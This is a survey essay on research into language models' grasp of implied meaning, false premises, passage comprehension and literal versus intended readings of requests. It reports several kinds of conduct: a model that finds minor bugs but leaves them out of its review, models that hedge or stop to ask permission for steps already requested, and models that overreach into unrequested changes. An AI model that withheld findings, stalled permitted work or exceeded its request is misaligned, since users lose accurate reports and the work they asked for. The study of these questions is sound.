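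Models avoided fewer traps in questions that contained more numbers, and the trend held within each of the four kinds of question. But the questions with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways. Li and colleagues' test is more convincing on this point because it changed only the distance and kept the rest of the question the same.

A short instruction to first check whether the task was physically possible raised the share of traps avoided from 26 to 57 per cent for GLM-5.1 and from 13 to 43 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Like BullshitBench, the test has no sound questions, so these gains don't show whether the instruction also makes models reject ordinary requests. Li and colleagues' results with paired questions suggest that it might.

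Some of the questions can also reasonably be read as misstatements. One user has failed an exam, mentions the fee for a retake, and plans to start studying "to raise the score of the exam from the day before yesterday". The expected reply is that nobody can change a past result. A tutor would probably assume that the student meant the retake, and help.

### Parking tickets from a brake

The pull of the 50 metres may be an example of language models' general tendency to favour words that usually go together. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 base models gave to unlikely events and impossible ones. One pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". It would be odd for an explorer to issue a parking ticket, but impossible for a brake.

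The models mostly preferred the possible event when the impossible word was unrelated to the rest of the sentence, as with "stamp". But every model scored at or below the 50 per cent expected from guessing when the impossible word fitted the topic and the possible one did not, as with "brake" and "explorer". The pattern was the same in English and Mandarin. In a family of models that differed mainly in size, the larger ones did no better on these pairs, and longer training didn't help.

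A base model's probabilities reflect which words tend to occur near each other as well as which events can happen, and "brake" is more likely than "explorer" in a sentence about a car. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would judge a brake capable of writing a ticket. The study did not test whether chat models could identify the possible event. It does show how word associations could push a model toward a wrong answer, and why answers given before any reasoning are the most vulnerable to this.

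World knowledge can also settle what a sentence means. In Turkish, a phrase like "who ran away from reporters" comes before the nouns it might describe, so in a sentence about a fashion model's bodyguard it could apply to either person. Most readers would choose the fashion model because they know who usually runs away from reporters. For *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, Karakaş (2026) wrote 40 such sentences. In half of them, the phrase more plausibly described the noun in the bodyguard's place, and in the other half, the noun in the fashion model's place.

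| | Chose the "bodyguard" noun when common sense favoured it | Chose it when common sense favoured the other noun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 Turkish speakers | 65% | 26% | +39 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1, small Turkish version | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 90% | −20 |

Karakaş concludes that people use this knowledge reliably and the models don't. The evidence is strong for people but weak for the models. Qwen3 was tested on only 20 of the sentences, so its apparent reversal depends on two of them. None of the three differences in the models' choices was statistically significant. People answered a question about who did what, while the researcher compared the probabilities that the models gave to two continuations. Two of the models were also very small.

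The result still contrasts usefully with the blended bartender case, where larger models relied too much on plausibility. In the Turkish sentences, both readings described possible events, and one was only slightly more likely than the other.

### Easy questions for the models of late 2026

None of the car wash studies tested the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested those models on 544 varied questions that are easy for people. The models had to, for example, count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, reverse a string of letters, or solve a small problem of everyday physics.

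The researchers started with questions that at least one strong model had got wrong in the spring or early summer of 2026. They kept those that at least three of four people solved, and wrote three close variants of each. Then they ran 18 models six times on every question. They measured accuracy on a single try and estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

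| | One try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct: reasoning and language | All 16 correct: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97% | 87% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97% | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96% | 81% | 84% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 74% | 83% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69% | 19% | 17% | 4% |

The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. Kelly and colleagues present the difference as a lack of reliability, which is only partly true of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have answered correctly 16 times in a row on only about 70 per cent of questions (0.978¹⁶). It managed 92 per cent because it got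 a few questions wrong every time and nearly all the others right every time.

People would not get full marks on the stricter measure either. Each person answered 90.8 per cent of the retained original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models scored on one try. If that rate held for the variants and the errors were independent, a person who tried each of the four versions once would get all four right only 68 per cent of the time. People also accept false premises. When a rejected draft question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

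Mistakes in visual perception, rather than failures to supply unstated facts, accounted for 73 per cent of the models' remaining errors. The models mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. On the stricter measure, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent on questions without images, compared with 64 to 89 per cent on questions with images. Reasoning also helped less with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score fell from 98 to 55 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 70 to 67 per cent on vision.

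Errors like the car wash one are much rarer. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, a model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong answers in 58,752 attempts, so such errors occurred in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, although most of the questions could not have produced one.

Reasoning and language was still not the best models' strongest area. On the stricter measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98 per cent in mathematical and rule-following tasks and 89 per cent here, equivalent to failing 2 of the 18 groups of questions. With so few groups, the true figure could be anywhere from 72 to 100 per cent. Only four of the groups test everyday physical common sense, and only three test implied meaning. The exam can therefore show that gross failures on simple text have become uncommon in these models,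 but not how often they would make the mistake of leaving the car at home.

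## Understanding whole passages

The car wash question is only two sentences long. A story or an article requires more of a reader, who has to remember earlier facts, combine them with later ones and draw conclusions that no single sentence supports. Zhou and colleagues tested this with only one horror story, which isn't enough to show how a model usually reads.

A better test would use many unfamiliar passages and ask separately about what each one states and what it only implies. A model that understands only the literal meaning should do well on the stated facts and badly on the implied ones.

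### Eleven stories from a medical test

The Discourse Comprehension Test is for patients whose understanding of speech may be impaired by brain damage. Its publishers keep the stories and questions out of public view, so they are unlikely to be in a chatbot's training data. Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2025), in *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans*, gave 11 of the test's 12 stories to GPT-4 in March 2024. Only one of the 11 had appeared as an example in a journal article.

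Each story describes a mildly funny event in about 200 words, at a level that suits an eleven-year-old. Eight yes-or-no questions follow. Four are about information the story states, in the story's own words, and four are about information the reader has to infer. In each group, two questions are about main ideas and two are about details mentioned only once. For comparison, the researchers used the answers of 40 adults without brain damage from an earlier study.

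GPT-4 never gave a wrong "yes" or "no". On six questions, all about implied information, it gave a reply such as "not specified" or "not mentioned". The researchers gave these hedges half a mark each. The last column, calculated here, gives them nothing:

| | People | GPT-4, hedges worth half | GPT-4, hedges worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated information (44 questions) | 96% | 100% | 100% |
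| Implied information (44 questions) | 90.5% | 93% | 86% |

With so few questions, any of these gaps between GPT-4 and people could be due to chance. But GPT-4's score on the implied questions is hard to explain if it relies on literal meaning. It would then have had to guess, and would have got about 22 of the 44 right. Instead, it gave definite answers to 38 of them, all correct.

The comparison with people is less secure because they heard each story once and answered from memory, while GPT-4 had the full text available. The researchers also didn't check how many of the questions a model could answer without the story, by judging what was generally plausible.

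### What "not specified" can mean

Five of GPT-4's six hedges were on the 22 questions about implied details, so it declined to answer nearly a quarter of them. People also did worst on implied details.

The story about Sally's wet hair implies that it rained but doesn't say so. Someone who then asks "Did it rain?" wants to know what the reader concludes. The reply "The story does not specify" is literally true, as it would be for any implied fact, but it only addresses whether the story mentions rain. A model could draw the right conclusion and still answer this literally because it treats only explicit statements as grounds for an answer.

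A hedge can also mean that the model did not draw the inference, or drew it and considered it too weak. Asking which answer is more likely, as in the version of the faux pas test that GPT-4 passed, would help to separate these cases. Shultz and colleagues did not try this, but they did something similar with summaries. GPT-4's ordinary summaries of the stories contained few inferences. When the researchers asked for main ideas that the story left unstated, it produced 54 that went beyond the test questions, or about five per story. So the inferences missing from its summaries were a poor guide to which ones it could make. The researchers reported no independent check that the stories supported the 54 inferences.

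Giving a hedged answer half a mark is reasonable when comparing GPT-4 with people, who always chose "yes" or "no". Random guesses in place of the six hedged answers would have earned three marks on average, the same total as the half marks. If GPT-4 would have chosen correctly on most of the six, forcing it to choose would have raised its score above 93 per cent.

Because the stories were easy, the researchers also gave GPT-4 harder texts from a practice version of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In one passage about the Dutch tulip market in the seventeenth century, an economist argues that a rare bulb could be worth a fortune because it would produce many cheap descendants. The question asks who is most like a person who bought a bulb at a very high price and sold one of the same variety for much less. The correct option is a publisher who pays an enormous sum for a novel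 and sells copies that nearly anyone can afford, since the novel, like the bulb, is valuable because it yields many cheap copies. Another option, an art dealer who pays too much for a painting and sells it at a loss, matches only the drop from a high price to a low one.

GPT-4 chose the publisher, explained that one novel yields many copies just as one bulb yields many bulbs, and answered all 14 questions in the set correctly. But the practice test and its explanations were already online, so this is weaker evidence than the stories.

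### Who did what to whom

Dentella, Günther and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion using much shorter texts in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024). They wrote 40 items with common verbs, no negation and no pronouns. In one, the text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. They asked seven models each question six times, three times with no length limit and three times requesting a one-word answer. They also tested 400 people, each on half of the questions.

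On average, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 got 83 per cent right, and Falcon and Llama 2 got 66 per cent. The other four did worse, and Bard, an early Google chatbot, scored below chance. People got about 90 per cent right and rarely changed their answers when asked the same question again. The researchers concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language.

This criticism is different from the one Zhou and colleagues made. A model that can't tell from the sentence about John, Mary and Lucy whether Mary deceived Lucy has missed the literal meaning. If these models were so bad at working out who did what, they could hardly have been answering questions from the literal meaning.

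An average over seven models also depends on which seven the researchers chose, and it hides the gap between GPT-4 and Bard. Dentella and colleagues anticipate this objection and compare GPT-4 with the best-performing people, 51 of whom made no mistakes. But those 51 are the top eighth of the group, so a model that beat most people would still lose that comparison.

In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same items to 120 new people. Half saw the text and the question together, as in the original study, and the other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared.

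| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, original study | About 90% |
| People who could reread the text | 85.2% |
| People who could not reread it | 73.0% |
| GPT-4, original study | 83% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues consider the version without rereading the better test of ordinary comprehension, since listeners can't replay a sentence. People did worse than GPT-4 on that version. But a language model has the whole text available while it answers, as the researchers acknowledge, so its situation is more like that of the people who could reread. Those people did slightly better than GPT-4 and clearly worse than the two reasoning models.

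The new human score with rereading is about five points below the original one. Rakshit and colleagues put this down to two very easy attention checks (such as whether a red door is red), which they believe the original score included. Dentella and colleagues report leaving the checks out. Either way, the checks made up only 5 per cent of the trials. Adding them, all answered correctly, would raise 85.2 per cent to

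0.95 × 85.2 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 85.9 per cent,

which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

### Was Mary kissed?

Rakshit and colleagues argue that many of the errors came from drawing inferences. One item begins "Cleo kissed Alice and Alice was kissed by Mary" and then adds that Mary kissed both Cleo and Alice. The question is "In this context, was Mary kissed?"

The text contains three different kisses. Cleo kisses Alice, Mary kisses Alice, and Mary kisses Cleo. Nobody kisses Mary, and the answer marked correct is "no". But people who get a kiss often return it, and the phrase "in this context" seems to invite readers to picture the scene. Each possible answer depends on what the reader adds to the words:

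| Answer | What the reader adds |
|---|---|
| "The text doesn't settle it" | Nothing |
| "No" (marked correct) | The text mentions every kiss that took place |
| "Yes" | Cleo or Alice kissed Mary back |

Taken strictly, the words alone don't settle the question, just as the words about Paul left open whether he got €50 when he had not mowed the lawn. But between "yes" and "no", "no" is the more literal answer, because it counts only the kisses in the text. A reader who answers "yes" has read too much into it, and a chatbot that took the text at face value would have got full marks.

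The pattern of errors supports this explanation. Sixteen of the 40 questions were about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. People in both new groups and in the original study made more errors on these questions, as did Bard and Gemini. Dentella and colleagues accept that some readers might take "kiss" as mutual and answer "yes" to a similar item.

Still, such inferences can't explain all the errors. A model that treated every kiss, hug and greeting as mutual but made no other mistakes would get at least 24 of the 40 questions right, or 60 per cent. Bard scored below chance, so it must have made other mistakes too. Some of the "yes" answers may not have come from sensible inferences either. The model Mixtral answered "yes" to the question about Mary on the grounds that she had taken part in kissing, but it never suggested that anyone had kissed her back. Its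 answer could reflect confusion about who kissed whom as easily as knowledge of how people behave.

### Right answers marked wrong

The original marking was also unreliable. Rakshit and colleagues showed the models' 840 free answers to 350 people and asked whether each was accurate. They overruled the original mark only if at least 80 per cent of an answer's judges disagreed with it. By this rule, 191 answers originally marked wrong were right, and 54 marked right were wrong. Correcting both would raise the models' average on free answers by

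(191 − 54) / 840 ≈ 16 percentage points.

Some of the original marks were clear mistakes. In one text, Molly laughed at Andrew. When asked if Andrew was laughed at, Falcon answered that Molly had laughed at him, and the coders marked this answer wrong.

In a more debatable case, Molly saw Mary hugging John, and Mary hugged Molly. Asked whether Molly hugged John, Mixtral replied that it did not have enough information. The expected answer was "no", and the coders marked the reply wrong, although their rule was to accept free answers with no clear error. The reply resembles GPT-4's "not specified", and here it is justified because nothing in the text specifies whether Molly hugged John.

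The new judges were also an imperfect standard, because for about 38 per cent of the answers, fewer than 80 per cent of the judges agreed on any verdict. If readers can't agree on whether an answer is accurate, a precise score is hard to defend, whether or not it favours the models.

In the original study, Llama 2's written answers were right 66 per cent of the time. Rakshit and colleagues instead used log-probability scoring, comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" after each item. The expected answer was more probable for all 40 items, though the preference was weaker for kisses, hugs and greetings. So the model had extracted more from the texts than its written answers showed.

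### The original authors' case

Dentella and her co-authors object in principle to evidence of that kind. In a related dispute about whether models can recognise grammatical sentences, *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) complains that critics make AI look better than it is by holding people and models to different standards. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025) adds that a probability is only a number for researchers to interpret, while a written answer is actual use of language. The objection is fair when the issue is what users can rely on, since they see only the answer. It is less convincing when the issue is whether a model has worked out who kissed whom, because the information must be somewhere in the model if its probabilities favour the right answer 40 times out of 40.

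Their best example requires no inference. One text includes the words "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", and the question is whether John read to Franck. Gemini answered that it was impossible to be sure, partly because what John was reading was unknown. The text states that John read to Franck, so "not enough information" is a wrong answer rather than a literal or cautious one.

The models also answered inconsistently. Even Falcon, the most consistent, gave the same answer all three times for only 83 per cent of the items. Rakshit and colleagues reply that a chatbot may treat a repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. That is plausible if the questions were repeated in the same conversation, as they believe, but a user who asks twice has a reason to want the same answer.

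The 2025 paper examined whether larger models close the gap. It asked Bard, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times whether each of 40 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, was correct English. GPT-4 was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for 80 people. But its lead came only from the grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5 per cent, which implies about 67 per cent on the ungrammatical ones. It also changed its answer slightly more often than people did. The researchers concluded that size alone was unlikely to solve the problem.

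These results provide little evidence about how models understand passages, because the task was to judge grammar and GPT-4's answers dated from September 2023. The three models also differed in much besides size. GPT-5's perfect score on the original comprehension items is more relevant, and is evidence against any fixed limit on what such models can do. But Dentella and colleagues had put the items and replies online, so newer models may have been trained on them. Testing the models on similar items with new names and verbs would show whether this explains the score.

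### Which inferences to keep

Readers do well on the puzzle texts by refusing to infer. In ordinary reading, the hard part is deciding which inferences are reasonable, and people and models may decide differently.

In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini read 30 short descriptions and list as many unstated facts as they could. Each model then reviewed its own list and rejected the facts it judged unsupported by the text. People sorted the same statements, including the rejected ones, into stated, deducible and wrong. Half of the descriptions were of social situations, and 205 students judged the statements about them. The other half came from a test of cause and effect and were shorter and more factual, and 75 paid online workers judged the statements about those.

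These are the shares of Mistral's statements that the model and most people rejected, calculated from the published table:

| | Social situations | Causes and effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral rejected | 22.5% | 14.8% |
| Most people rejected | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| Both rejected | 4.2% | 3.0% |

Both models were significantly stricter than people about statements on social situations, and people accepted about four in five of those that Mistral rejected. Neither model was significantly stricter about statements on causes and effects. Mistral and the online workers rejected similar numbers of these statements, but mostly different ones.

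The models were also cautious about the order of events. When asked which of two events in a social situation came first, they answered "no clear relation" a third of the time, compared with 7 per cent for people. Many of the answers they missed needed only common sense about the usual order of events. As with GPT-4's hedges, the models seem to have assumed that they couldn't know what the text left unstated.

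Some of this strictness came from the researchers' prompt. They asked the models not to be excessively strict, but gave them worked examples that were fairly strict. In one example, they rejected the idea that people who have been classmates for five years are friends, and in another, that someone who complains to a school principal expects the principal to solve the problem. Many readers would accept both. Different examples might have made the models more generous.

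Rakshit and colleagues found that the standard a model applies can shift in a similar way. They had GPT-4o rate seven difficult sentences for grammaticality. With neutral instructions, its ratings broadly followed those of ordinary people (a correlation of 0.60), who disagreed with the linguists' official verdict on six of the seven. When told to answer as an expert in formal syntax, GPT-4o agreed with the linguists on five. A model's strictness under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it always reads that way.

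Strictness also doesn't explain most of what the models missed. People suggested many more facts that belonged on the lists. For social situations, the models had listed and then rejected only about a tenth of these. They had never listed the rest, although the prompt asked for as many facts as possible.

The same models could also be too quick to treat a character's words as fact. In one description, Robin knows that Kai wants her to like an outfit, so when Kai asks, Robin says that she loves it. A model listed "Robin loves outfit" as a stated fact, but people marked it wrong, presumably because they suspected a polite lie. In another, a sales assistant accuses a girl of stealing, and a model recorded that the girl steals.

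These mistakes are closer to what Zhou and colleagues meant by presuming that a text is correct, though the model treated a character's words as correct, not the text itself. They aren't literal readings either. The descriptions report only what Robin and the sales assistant said, so a strictly literal reader would have left open whether Robin liked the outfit and whether the girl stole anything.

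Both models were old by 2026 standards, and 30 descriptions is a small sample. Different groups of people judged the two halves, so the apparent change in human strictness may also reflect differences between the groups.

### Othello before he was jealous

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on harder material, using 236 open questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Human experts compared each reply with an ideal answer and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points. Of the 17 models, Claude Fable 5 did best with 72 per cent of the available points, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol with 60 per cent.

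No humans took the test, so the scores can't show whether the models read worse than an ordinary person. Many questions require specialist analysis that most people could not do. The differences between kinds of question are more informative. On average, the models earned 48 per cent of the points on propositional logic but only 25 per cent on a group of 20 questions that includes some with misleading premises and some with deliberately altered wording.

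According to Foster and colleagues, the models often gave a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the words. One question quotes the speech in which Othello calls Desdemona "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions. But he makes the speech before he has any suspicions, and "wretch" could be a term of affection in Shakespeare's English. The models averaged 29 per cent on this question.

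The question presupposes that Othello is jealous, and the play is famous for jealousy. A model that answers wrongly may be accepting the false premise, or it may be giving the usual account of Othello regardless of how the question is worded. Asking neutrally what the speech expresses would distinguish between these explanations.

Another question, which has no such premise, presents an argument in a familiar logical form but moves from a statement about the past to a conclusion about the future. Of the 17 replies, 13 got partial credit. Models often recognised the form but did not explain the change of tense. The models that solved the original version of an altered riddle made a similar mistake, recognising the type of text but overlooking the detail that mattered.

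Some low scores do not reflect a failure to understand. In one exchange, a speaker announces a lot of backstory, and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". Full credit required both readings, and the models averaged 12 per cent. DeepSeek R1 chose "leave it out". Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "tell me", after mentioning the other sense of "drop" and dismissing it in this context. But a friend in a real conversation would also have to settle on one meaning, or ask. Someone who knows "drop" as slang for releasing something, such as an album, might well choose Gemini's reading. The question tests whether a model can explain an ambiguity as a linguist would, which is a different skill from understanding the reply.

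The models also made mistakes in both directions on the same text. For one question, they were given Hamlet's soliloquy about suicide, rewritten in the style of a chatbot, and asked to analyze the change. All 17 replies scored zero, mainly because they did not explain how the new style turned the speech into a parody. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice, which is much closer to reading the words literally, as the user's own sincere statement.

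Over-reading was also a problem. In one bar conversation, Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's phone number from memory. She asks where he got "this number", and he answers that he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. The open model GPT-OSS 120B explained that Rob had bought a vinyl record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. It correctly inferred that "number" had a second meaning, but made up a story to supply one. Of the two automatic judges, the small model Qwen3 14B gave this explanation full marks, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it none.

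The benchmark's marks are uncertain. Only one person scored each reply, and the scorers could see which model had written it. For roughly 50 questions, the ideal answer was just one example of a good reply. Still, when GPT-5.6 Sol marked new replies to reworded questions, it ranked the models almost exactly as the human scorers had. On the questions with misleading premises or altered wording, it gave the models 85 per cent for relevance, 45 per cent for accuracy and 22 per cent for covering the points in the ideal answer. The replies usually stayed on the subject of the passage but missed what was unusual about it.

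## Requests: following the wording or the intention

The right answer to a question about a story can usually be found from the story itself, but the right response to a request depends on what the person wants, which they may not have fully stated. A model that follows the wording exactly may still have understood what the user meant, because developers can train a model to follow only the literal instructions.

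### One heading, several readings

Suppose a user gives a model a 12-page report and writes, "Fix the heading on page one." The heading misspells the company's name, and so do the headings on the other 11 pages.

| Reading | What the model does | Cost if the user wanted something else |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Corrects page one | Eleven headings are still wrong, and the user has to ask again or sends out the report without noticing |
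| Intended | Corrects all 12 headings | The user has to find and undo 11 changes |
| Overreaching | Corrects the headings, rewrites the introduction and changes the font | The user has to check the whole report and may lose wording they chose carefully |

The middle row is based on the assumption that the user wants every heading corrected, which is a safe guess for a misspelt name but less safe for the heading's colour. As with "some", what the words imply depends on what the speaker knows. A user who had looked through the whole report and still wrote "page one" would probably mean only that page, while one who had opened only the first page would probably want all the headings to match.

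The model could also correct page one and mention that the other pages have the same mistake. The user then reads one more sentence and can have the rest corrected with a one-word reply.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published aims for their models that fall between reading a request literally and overreaching. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but doesn't have to fix them. By the same reasoning, it should at least mention the other 11 headings.

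Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should consider the intention and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. They must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, a model may advise a user who has fallen out with a colleague, but may not write to the colleague on its own initiative.

### What developers report about their models

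The companies also write guides for programmers who build products on their models, and these describe how the models behave. According to *Using GPT-4.1*, OpenAI trained that 2025 model to follow instructions "more literally than its predecessors", which had inferred users' intentions more freely. OpenAI adds that one clear sentence is almost always enough to correct an unwanted reading. *Using GPT-5.5* lists literal and thorough reading under improved instruction following. Both guides present literalness as something customers can use.

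Anthropic reported a similar change in 2025. It had trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and warned that customers who liked how earlier models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for that.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* is the most explicit source, describing a model that interprets prompts "literally and explicitly, particularly at lower effort levels". Effort is a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a reply. Opus 4.8 does not extend an instruction from one item to another unless told to, and it does not infer requests that the user didn't make. It would presumably correct only the heading on page one. Anthropic recommends stating the scope, as in "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one".

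The advantage of following the wording is predictability. A company that runs thousands of documents through one carefully worded prompt wants the model to treat them all alike, and a model that improvises, even to be helpful, could spoil the results.

More effort makes the model less literal here, whereas Kou and colleagues found that more thinking usually made models more literal about "some" and "or". The two findings are compatible. Taking "some" to mean "possibly all" is a point of logic, which a model may reach by thinking. Extending a correction to 11 more pages is extra work, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 does only the work the user requested at low and medium effort.

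A literal reading can also hide what a model has found. Suppose a programmer asks for a code review and adds "only report high-severity issues". The programmer may have meant this loosely, as a request not to nitpick, and older models may have taken it that way. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly, identify the minor bugs, and then leave them out. A test that counts reported bugs could show a decline even though the model has become better at finding them.

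The guides for newer models are less uniform. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* does not mention literal reading. It warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intention is unclear. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all the current Claude models, describes Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 as following instructions literally, but does not say this of Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. This is only weak evidence that the newest models are less literal, because the entries for those models list differences from earlier models and would omit an unchanged habit.

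There is better evidence that the models have changed. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, that model can add steps nobody requested or apply its own judgement about what the task should be, yet it may still take "only report high-severity issues" literally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a model that sometimes fixes nearby code without being told to, and sometimes stops to ask permission for a step the original request already covered.

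The same model can therefore overreach in one task and be literal in another, so "literal" is a poor description of a whole model. The kind of instruction may explain some of the difference. A request to add a feature doesn't specify how much else to change, so it leaves more to interpret than an explicit limit does.

Developers use the word "literal" more loosely than linguists do. Anthropic's general guide gives the example "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" Claude will sometimes respond by listing suggestions when the user wanted it to make the changes. Taken literally, the sentence asks only whether Claude is able to suggest changes, and the answer is "yes". Claude goes beyond that meaning when it offers suggestions, but it doesn't make the second, less certain inference that the user wants the code changed.

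The same guide includes two opposite ready-made instructions, so a programmer can choose how much Claude does without being asked. One tells Claude to infer the most useful action and carry it out, and the other tells it to change nothing unless the user clearly asks.

Giving the reason for an instruction can help a model handle cases the instruction doesn't mention. Anthropic contrasts the order "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech program will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. A model that knows the reason could also avoid other symbols the program can't pronounce.

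The guides give customers practical advice. They show what the companies noticed and, for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, what the companies trained the models to do, but they don't measure how often a model reads a request too literally or too freely.

Even the most literal model must sometimes guess, because no request covers everything. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), someone who works with the programming tool Claude Code compares a prompt to a map and the actual code to the territory. When the prompt leaves something out, Claude has to act on its best guess of what the user wants.

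### Telling the model what a message is for

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested whether people prefer replies from a model given a hint about the user's purpose. They wrote 30 messages that implied a wish for information, implied a wish for guidance, or mainly expressed a feeling. In one of their examples, "I don't know how to start this assignment" literally reports only a lack of knowledge but implies a wish for guidance.

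Five models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, replied to such messages with and without a brief definition of the relevant type in the prompt. Then 84 people rated the replies for relevance and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated 20 items, one at a time. The definition raised the average ratings by these amounts:

| What the message implied | Relevance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for guidance | +0.25 | +0.40 |
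| A feeling | +0.36 | +0.33 |
| A wish for information | +0.21 | +0.07 |

The overall gains were statistically significant, but neither gain in the last row was. In a follow-up, 29 other people compared pairs of replies and chose the one written with the definition 67.6 per cent of the time. This figure doesn't show how often people would prefer such replies in general, because the researchers chose the ten pairs from those with especially large rating differences.

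The models did not have to work out the purpose of a message, since the definition revealed it. The study therefore shows that people like replies that address the implied purpose, but not that models can identify it. In a separate test, models sorted the 30 messages into the three types. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human choice on 26 messages and GPT-3.5 on 10, as many as it would get by guessing. GPT-4o could apparently infer most of the purposes without help, so any improvement the definition made to its replies came mainly from prompting it to act on them. The study found no difference in benefit between models, but it had too little data on each model to rule one out.

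The definition may not explain the result, because the prompt that contained it was also more detailed. The researchers did not test a definition of the wrong type or general advice of similar length. They also did not include purely literal messages, so the ratings can't show whether the same prompt would make a model find implied meanings that aren't there.

The purposes of the messages were not always clear to people either. When 51 people sorted the messages by type, about 72 per cent chose the most popular answer for a typical message, and only 43 per cent did for one message. When readers disagree this much, a model may do better to ask what the sender meant.

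### Guessing or paying to ask

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had models build structures from coloured blocks on a grid, following written instructions. Some instructions left out a colour or a number, and the models had to choose between guessing and asking. For example, a speaker might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for a stack of two blocks beside it. The natural inference is that the second stack should be blue too.

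Each model built structures for two speakers, "Pragmatic Pia" and "Literal Lisa", who gave 20 instructions each. Twelve of each speaker's instructions left something unstated. The natural inference about what was missing was always right for Pia but was right in only four of the 12 cases for Lisa, so a model could trust what Lisa said but not what she seemed to imply. After each structure, the model learnt what the speaker had wanted, which gave it a chance to notice the difference between the two.

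In the first experiment, the models could not ask questions but rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They made the natural inference for 89 to 98 per cent of Pia's incomplete instructions, without being given any examples. When Lisa gave the incomplete instructions, confidence was lower than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Their confidence in complete instructions did not depend on the speaker. So the models, GPT-5.1 in particular, distinguished to some extent between what Lisa said and what they had inferred from it.

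In the second experiment, Build What I Mean, a correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The model could ask one question per instruction. It lost 5 points for asking, and the answer was always correct.

A model that asks and then builds correctly ends up with 10 − 5 = 5 points. A model that guesses, and is right with probability *p*, can expect

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points.

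Asking earns 5 points, while acting on the natural inference earns 20*p* − 10 on average, where *p* is the probability that the inference is right. Asking is therefore better when *p* is below 75 per cent. With Pia, the inference is always right and earns 10 points, so asking would earn 5 fewer. With Lisa, it is right a third of the time and loses 3.3 points on average, so the model should ask.

The table compares the models with three imaginary builders who never misplace a block. The points are calculated here from the published accuracy and numbers of questions:

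| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never asks, always makes the natural inference | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every gap | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
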